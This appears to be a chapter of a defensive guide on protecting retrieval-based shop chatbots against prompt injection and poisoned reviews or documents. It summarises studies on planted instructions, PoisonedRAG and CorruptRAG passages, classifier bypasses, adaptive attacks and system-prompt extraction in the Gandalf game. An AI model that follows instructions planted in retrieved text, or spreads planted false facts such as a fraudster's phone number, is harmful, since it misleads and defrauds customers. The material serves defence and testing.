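Kaya and colleagues tested whether customers' text was already reaching chatbots on real sites. They randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Of these shops, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 showed them on product pages. They asked the chatbot at each of the 36 shops up to five questions, such as why a named customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots replied with details from the reviews.

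With a sample of 100, this suggests that roughly 8–21% of such shops are exposed. The test probably missed some exposed shops, because several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. But the test shows only that reviews reach the model. For ethical reasons, the researchers planted nothing on real sites, so they could not measure how often an attack would work there.

In local tests, 15 of the 17 plugins collected visitors' text along with the site's own. The researchers warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about this risk, but neither had acted by the time the study appeared.

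### Where the software puts the retrieved text

Kaya and colleagues measured the effect of planted instructions in their simulated water-bottle shop. They added a comment to a product page with an instruction for the chatbot to look up a rival brand. They included the product's name in the comment so that the chatbot would retrieve it. An honest customer then asked about the product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot used its web search tool to look up the rival and showed the customer the links.

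The researchers inserted the retrieved text either at the end of the system prompt or as a separate message under the system, assistant, user or tool role. They also tried *wrapping* the text, which means putting tags around it to mark it as data. They ran each combination ten times on the same 11 models as before. The table gives the average success rates for two of the three system prompts.

| Where the retrieved text goes | Weak prompt, unwrapped | Weak prompt, wrapped | Hardened prompt, unwrapped | Hardened prompt, wrapped |
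|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| System message (OpenAI's 5 models only) | 38% | 8% | 24% | 2% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 18% | 10% | 21% |
| User message | 31% | 24% | 38% | 31% |
| Tool message | 13% | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role was the safest overall. The wrapped system message looks slightly better in two columns only because it was tested on fewer models. On OpenAI's models alone, attacks in wrapped text under the tool role succeeded in 4% of runs with the weak prompt and in none with the hardened one.

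Text at the end of the system prompt had no effect on six of the models. But it worked in 70–100% of runs on o4-mini, 70–90% on Claude Sonnet 4, 90–100% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 50–100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kaya and colleagues suggest that larger, more advanced models are better at following extra instructions placed there. Size can't fully explain this, since o4-mini is a small model and the text never worked on GPT-4o.

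With a hardened prompt and the tool role, 5–10% of attacks still succeeded. When the text was also wrapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed the comment in seven of its ten runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three, while the other nine models never obeyed it. Wrapping helped OpenAI's models but could make Gemini models more vulnerable. Under the assistant role with the hardened prompt, it raised the Gemini models' average attack success rate from 13% to 63%.

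Of the 15 plugins that collect visitors' text, only one uses the safest arrangement, which is to insert the text under the tool role. Seven insert it under the system role, four under the assistant role and three under the user role.

These rates could be higher with blunter wording, which was sometimes about four times as effective in a smaller trial. The experiment depended on a search tool, so it doesn't show how often a planted instruction would change the answers of a chatbot without tools.

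### The two conditions for a false fact

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions that a planted text must meet. The *retrieval condition* is that the search returns the text for the question the attacker has in mind. The *generation condition* is that the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. If r is the chance of retrieval and g is the chance of the intended answer once the model has the text, then

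chance of success = r × g

The researchers used a separate part of each text to meet each condition. A language model wrote a short passage that stated the false answer as fact, and the researchers put a copy of the target question in front of it to make the text more similar to the question. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The chatbot retrieved five passages per question and answered with PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

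| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Planted text that contained only the question was always retrieved but almost never produced the false answer, so retrieval alone is not enough. Planted false facts also worked better than planted instructions, partly because they were retrieved more often. On a second set of questions, where the search found nearly all of both, the gap was smaller, with false facts succeeding 99% of the time and instructions 93%.

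These results are now mostly historical, partly because the models are old. Korn (2026) also argues in *Architecture Matters* that when an attacker supplies all five retrieved passages, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence. That is a fair criticism of the Wikipedia experiment, but an attacker could supply all five passages to a shop's chatbot that retrieves customer reviews, because one person can post five reviews under five names.

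### One planted passage against newer models

Later attacks need less text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants one passage per question. The passage claims that many sources are out of date and that the latest data confirm the false answer.

Korn tested a version of this attack on GPT-5 mini, using 921 questions and ten retrieved passages per question, at most one of them planted. For comparison, Korn also planted a false passage with no special wording. For each system, the table covers the questions it answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted passage.

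| System | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG passage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot, one search | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Model can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten copies of the model debate, one passage each | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Model works through about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The ordinary passage reached the standard chatbot for about 61.5% of the questions. Multiplying this by 49.3% gives about 30%, close to the 30.7% success rate that Korn measured. The CorruptRAG passage was retrieved almost every time, so its success depended almost entirely on the model.

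A planted passage can work without openly attacking other sources. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented each false fact as a plausible update and invented events and institutions to confirm it. Planting one such document per question succeeded in 61–91% of cases on four small open models. The indexes held between about 115 and 9,139 genuine passages, so they were closer in size to a shop's index than to Wikipedia.

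These attacks may succeed less often on real sites. *Confundo* (2026) notes that real systems don't index documents word for word, and found that slight rephrasing could halve an attack's effect.

### Old pages that nobody planted

A false fact can also reach the index without an attacker, such as when Northbeck changes its returns period but leaves the old policy online. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models genuine documents that had gone out of date. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without documents. The effect was much smaller in law (12 of 46) and in small samples on software and platform policies.

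The usual instruction to rely on the retrieved text makes this worse. The researchers told two small open models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. The share of correct medical answers that the document overturned then rose from 37% to 75% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 30% to 66% on Llama 3.1 8B. Northbeck still needs such an instruction because the model can't know the shop's current policy from training. The shop therefore has to control what the index contains.

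Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6–10 percentage points when the dates were correct. This would be risky at Northbeck, because a review posted yesterday could rank above a policy written last year. Stating when a rule stopped applying worked far better. Two large models given that information switched to the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. Northbeck should delete expired policies, or mark them with an end date if customers still need them for past orders.

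### Leaving visitors' text out of the index

The most reliable defence is not to index text written by strangers, because the model then never receives any instructions or false facts they plant.

Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster, a tool that marks the parts of a web page that hold user-generated content, so that the operator can exclude them. Because websites usually keep reviews and comments in their own containers in the page's code, the tool groups text by its position in the code. It then asks a language model to look for signs such as usernames, timestamps and question-and-answer threads. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right containers and wrongly marked only one, at a cost of about $0.05 per page.

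Checking 500 product pages would cost Northbeck $25. If the pages all use the same template, Northbeck could check only a few and repeat the check after a redesign. A programmer who knows the template could exclude the reviews without the tool, or fill the index from the product database instead of the website. None of this helps if the false text comes from a source Northbeck trusts, such as a supplier's manual or a hijacked employee account.

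Excluding reviews also stops the chatbot from telling customers whether other people's tents leaked. Northbeck could have the software show relevant reviews in a separate box, labelled as customers' opinions, without passing them to the model. Checking reviews for honesty before indexing them is a poor alternative. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell AI-written fake reviews from real ones.

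### Labels and cleaning

The tool role and wrapping add almost no overhead, so Northbeck should use the tool role in any case and wrap the text if tests on its own model show a benefit. They are unlikely to help against false facts, because they mark the text as something the model shouldn't follow instructions from but should still rely on for facts.

Cleaning the text before indexing has the same limit. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) includes it among the defences in a benchmark of attacks through social web content. Cleaning removes risky formatting and converts unusual characters to standard ones, which can expose or remove instructions hidden from human readers, but a false phone number in plain English passes through unchanged. The benchmark also covers a rule that ties answers to sources. This would stop a false fact only if the software also took into account who wrote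 the source, since the planted review is itself a source.

### Filters for planted passages

Many researchers have tried to detect planted passages after the search and before the model answers. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that these filters often rely on traces of how the test texts were made. When they removed the copied question from the front of the PoisonedRAG texts, a filter called RAGuard missed 76% of them, up from 19%. The search still retrieved 93% of the shortened texts. At least eight of 21 published evaluations of defences used texts that contained the question, so their detection rates may not show how well the defences would catch a fraudster's review.

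Filters also discard harmless passages. In the same tests, a filter that looks for contradictions between passages removed 42% of the harmless ones. At Northbeck, the discarded passages could easily include the returns policy.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared defences against false facts, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One defence, TrustRAG, filters the retrieved passages and then tries to resolve conflicts between the rest. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, TrustRAG reduced the share of answers that endorsed the false fact from 35% to 11% on one set of questions and from 42% to 7% on another. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised that share to 61% and 55%. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so newer models may respond differently, but Northbeck should test any such warning before using it.

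TrustRAG's results may not carry over to a shop's chatbot. The test questions were about general knowledge, and a model may have learned many of the answers in training, but it can get Northbeck's refunds number only from the documents it is given.

### Checking one source against another

*Corroboration* means accepting a claim only if other sources support it. Korn's results suggest that it can help against false facts, since the systems that searched again or read far more text resisted them better. But Korn could not tell how much of the improvement came from the extra evidence rather than from how the systems processed it.

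Checking passages against each other fails when the attacker controls most of them. Dahal and Xiong tested a method adapted from RobustRAG, which combines evidence from separate passages. On one set of questions, the share of its answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 38% when one of the five passages was planted to 71% when all five were. A detector based on search scores went from intercepting 59 of 60 false answers to none, presumably because no passage stood out any more.

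A small shop is especially exposed to this because its returns policy may appear on only one page, which five planted reviews would outnumber. Northbeck should count independent authors instead of passages, and accept only its own pages as evidence for policies, prices and contact details. The server can enforce part of this with the check it already uses for prices, by holding back any reply that contains a phone number or web address that isn't on an approved list. This would stop the fraudster's number however convincing the review was, but it wouldn't catch a false claim that a stove is safe in a closed tent.

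### Recording which chunks produced each answer

When a customer reports a false answer, Northbeck needs to find the text it came from. Of the 15 plugins that collect visitors' text, only two show the retrieved sources in their dashboards. For another five, the operator can find the sources in the model provider's logs.

For every reply, Northbeck should record the retrieved chunks, the pages they came from and the date the software collected them. An employee can then trace the fraudulent number to the March review, delete the review, remove it from the index and search for other conversations that used the same chunk. Lu and colleagues mention two research systems for this kind of tracing, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. Records help trace both planted instructions and false facts, but only after someone has noticed a problem. On a site without accounts, Northbeck may be unable to warn customers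 who have already called the number.

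## Defences that serve against several threats

Northbeck's list of approved phone numbers would block a false number whether it came from a planted review, a manipulative visitor or the model's own mistake. The list is an example of *containment*, which limits what a bad reply can do. Other examples are removing unnecessary tools, calculating discounts in code and keeping employees' documents in a separate index. *Prevention* makes a bad reply less likely, through the model's training, the system prompt or a guard classifier.

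### Whether only containment gives guarantees

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued for containment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

David C instead compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but a language model remains "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Northbeck's chatbot always processes text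 from strangers, so it may look up stock levels, as any visitor can, but shouldn't be able to issue refunds.

The argument understates how well a model can learn to separate instructions from data. In one 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the planted instruction in all 1,824 scenarios, though no test can show that a model will resist every future attack. This tendency is also learned, and it varies between models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. Some favoured the system message, some the user message, and for others the message role made no difference.

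Containment gives guarantees only for rules that a programmer can state exactly and has implemented correctly. Code can enforce a maximum discount, but it can't decide whether advice about a stove is safe. It can also have bugs, as Eurostar's signature check did. A chatbot without tools has few actions to restrict, and most of the harm it can do comes from what it says. Northbeck's only defences against a dangerous answer about gas are fixed replies and prevention. It should use containment wherever code can enforce a rule, and prevention for the rest.

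### How models learn the instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI first trained a model to rank its instructions. For compatible instructions, OpenAI split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages with different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, OpenAI trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the less authoritative one, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to say.

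The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against system-prompt extraction by 63%. It also raised resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system message and harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI study, trained GPT-5 Mini against an opponent:

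1. Each task has a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it.
2. An attacker model writes a message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule. It tries the message on the latest version of GPT-5 Mini and revises it, within a fixed number of attempts.
3. GPT-5 Mini answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.
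4. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. Refusing these counts as a failure, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its success rate against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In ordinary chats, it won 66% of comparisons with an older model, o1, down from 71%.

Guo and colleagues also define the hierarchy mathematically. B₀ is the set of all possible replies. Taking the message roles in order of authority, let Cᵢ be the set of replies that role i's instructions allow. Then

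Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if this leaves at least one reply

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Northbeck's system prompt limits the chatbot to replies about camping equipment, orders and returns. A request to reply in Spanish is compatible with that limit, so the model follows it. A request for an essay on photosynthesis conflicts with the limit, so the model ignores it. But a planted review might tell the chatbot to add a phone number to every answer. If no other instruction forbids this, a model that ignores only conflicting instructions would comply. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction found in web pages and tool results. Northbeck should state in its system prompt that retrieved passages are information and never instructions.

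### How well current models follow it

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. In some tests a user's message conflicted with the system prompt, and in others an instruction hidden in a tool result interfered with the user's task. The table shows how often models followed the instruction with more authority.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result, no warning | User against tool result, detailed warning |
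|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

A warning in the system prompt about instructions in tool results greatly helped Grok 4.20 but did almost nothing for Qwen-3. An operator who chooses a model because it obeys the system prompt may therefore get one that is easily misled by planted text.

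Models averaged 93.8% at keeping to permitted subjects and opinions, but only 45.4% at resisting planted instructions to misreport a source. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt told models to ignore attempts to override a rule.

These messages came from fixed templates, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. OpenAI tests newer models with GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77%. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap again suggests that planted text is harder to defend against. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, as significantly more robust to prompt injection.

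### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier can block an attack that the model's training doesn't stop. Checking the visitor's message can save the cost of generating a reply, while checking the reply can catch an attack that looked harmless when it arrived.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output classifiers built at Anthropic to keep its models from helping with weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permitted explaining household chemicals, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model wrote examples of each category, and software added translations, rewordings and known jailbreak techniques. The researchers trained the classifiers on the results. The output classifier scores the reply after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer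 partway through.

With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Testers later got past these classifiers by splitting harmful requests into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had a classifier read each reply together with the conversation. This increased computation by half, so they put a check that needs less computation in front. In the final system, a *probe* checks the chatbot model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content, which adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the software combines the two scores.

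| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reply checked with conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In about 198,000 attempts, testers found only one serious flaw in the final system, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A single case is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million attempts, so it doesn't prove that the final system is safer than the old one. The evidence that it needs less computation is much clearer. The study compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the researchers'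 own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of requests.

Northbeck benefits from such guards if its model's maker runs them, but they don't cover refunds or homework. Northbeck can't attach a probe to a rented model because it has no access to the model's internal calculations. It could copy the rest of the method by listing what its chatbot may and may not say, generating examples and training a small classifier. A larger model would check only the messages that the classifier flags.

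### What adaptive testing did to published defences

An *adaptive attack* is designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

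Two of the defences resemble measures Northbeck might use. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four filters failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%.

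These rates are too pessimistic as a forecast for a camping shop. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attacks plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks on the filters also used the filters' confidence scores, which Northbeck's visitors never see. But more than 500 people joined a contest without access to those scores, and in a selected group of tests they collectively broke every defence, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

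A fixed test set overstates protection because it measures an average, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point. If a set contains ten attacks of each of 20 types and a filter blocks every type except one, the filter scores 95%. An attacker who tries one attack of each type will get through within 20 attempts, and can then keep using the type that worked. The score is even less reliable if the designers trained the defence on the same published attacks.

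### Gandalf

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) collected adaptive attacks through a public game run by the security company Lakera. Each level had a different defence and a chatbot with a password in its system prompt. Players sent messages until they extracted the password or gave up. In October and November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 messages to chatbots running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini. Players had to enter the password to reach the next level, so the study didn't need a model to judge which attacks had worked.

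They combined security and usability in one score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, and R is the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The operator chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much honest visitors' convenience matters. Suppose filter A stops 90% of attackers and blocks nothing in 99% of honest sessions, while filter B stops 97% of attackers and blocks nothing in 93% of honest sessions. With λ = 0.5, B scores higher, at 0.950 to A's 0.945. With λ = 0.9, A scores higher, at 0.981 to B's 0.934.

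R doesn't measure all the harm a defence can do. Strict system prompts shortened the chatbots' answers to harmless questions, even when the chatbots didn't refuse.

Combining defences worked well because they caught different attacks. One test tried a word check, a second model and a strict prompt, and only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by every one of them. When a game level used all three, only 3–6% of the players who reached it got the password.

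The researchers also tried an *adaptive defence*, which uses the session's history. Ending a session after three flagged messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the filters. This works because most successful attackers fail several times first, and some of those failures trigger a filter.

The effect on honest visitors is less certain. The researchers built the honest sessions by joining unrelated messages, so false alarms were spread at random. A real customer whose question triggers the filter, however, will probably reword it and trigger the filter again. Northbeck should therefore offer a link to its staff after three flags. An attacker can open a new session, but loses the conversation built up so far.

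### The arithmetic of a good filter

Suppose a site busier than Northbeck's has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 0.5% are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and blocks 1% of the honest ones.

| | Conversations | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Honest | 99,500 | 995 | 98,505 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,470 | 98,530 |

The filter turns away 995 honest visitors for every 475 attackers, so it is worth having only if the average attack it stops would do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as turning away one customer. Someone getting free homework help does far less harm than that, but a fraudster who could misdirect other customers might do far more.

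The site could turn away fewer honest visitors by sending the 1,470 blocked conversations to a second, more careful check. If this check recognised 95% of the attacks and cleared 90% of the honest visitors, the site would still stop 451 attacks but turn away only about 100 honest visitors. The second check would run on only 1.5% of conversations. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes, but two filters trained on the same examples may block the same harmless questions.

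### What retries do to the remaining 5%

The table allows each attacker only one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and all 500 attackers try 20 times, the share who get through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

That is 321 attackers instead of 25. Ending each session after three flagged messages would reduce the number to about 71, provided nobody started a new session.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. The number stays at about 25 if attackers only resend the same message, and could exceed 321 if they learn from each refusal.

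Attackers also use different methods. Perhaps 25 of the 500 have one that always works, and the other 475 have methods that never do. Retrying then makes no difference until someone posts a working method on a forum and all 500 can get in. The filter's catch rate is 95% in each of these cases, so to tell them apart an operator has to let testers retry and count how many eventually succeed.

### Testing before launch

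Northbeck could test its chatbot in five steps:

1. **Check the code.** A programmer sends requests that break each fixed rule, such as a forged system message or a discount above the limit. The server should reject every one.
2. **Measure false refusals.** Employees put several hundred real customer questions to the chatbot, including awkward ones about burns, competitors and complaints.
3. **Run a fixed set of known attacks.** A failure reveals a problem, but a pass proves little. The set is most useful for finding out whether a later change has made something worse.
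4. **Let people attack it.** Testers who know how the defences work spend a few days trying to get round them. Northbeck records how many attempts each tester needs for a first success.
5. **Run the filter silently.** For a few weeks the filter records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Employees then read those messages.

The testers should use the real website, because the software around a classifier can fail even when the classifier works. During a bug bounty programme for an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

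Anthropic has also published an example of the fifth step. Cunningham and colleagues ran their new system in this way on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and so obtained the 0.05% refusal rate. Northbeck will have no live traffic until it launches the chatbot, so it could start with a small share of its visitors and keep the limits in code switched on throughout.

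### Monitoring after launch

David C recommends recording the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it before it succeeds. Repeated flags in one session are a similar warning.

Reading the blocked messages shows whether the filter is too strict. In the example above, about 68 of every 100 blocked conversations come from honest users. If a later sample of 100 contains 90 from honest users, either the filter has become stricter or fewer people are attacking the site.

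Successful attacks are much harder to find. Only 25 of the 98,530 conversations that pass the filter are hostile, or about one in 3,900, so an employee who reads 1,000 at random will probably find none. Reading conversations with unusual features is more efficient, such as those with very long replies, several near-misses with the filter or a sum of money that isn't in the product database. Reading some at random is still worthwhile, since a new kind of attack may have none of these features.

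The model's maker may change the model without changing its name, so Northbeck should use a fixed version where one is available and repeat its tests on the next version before switching.
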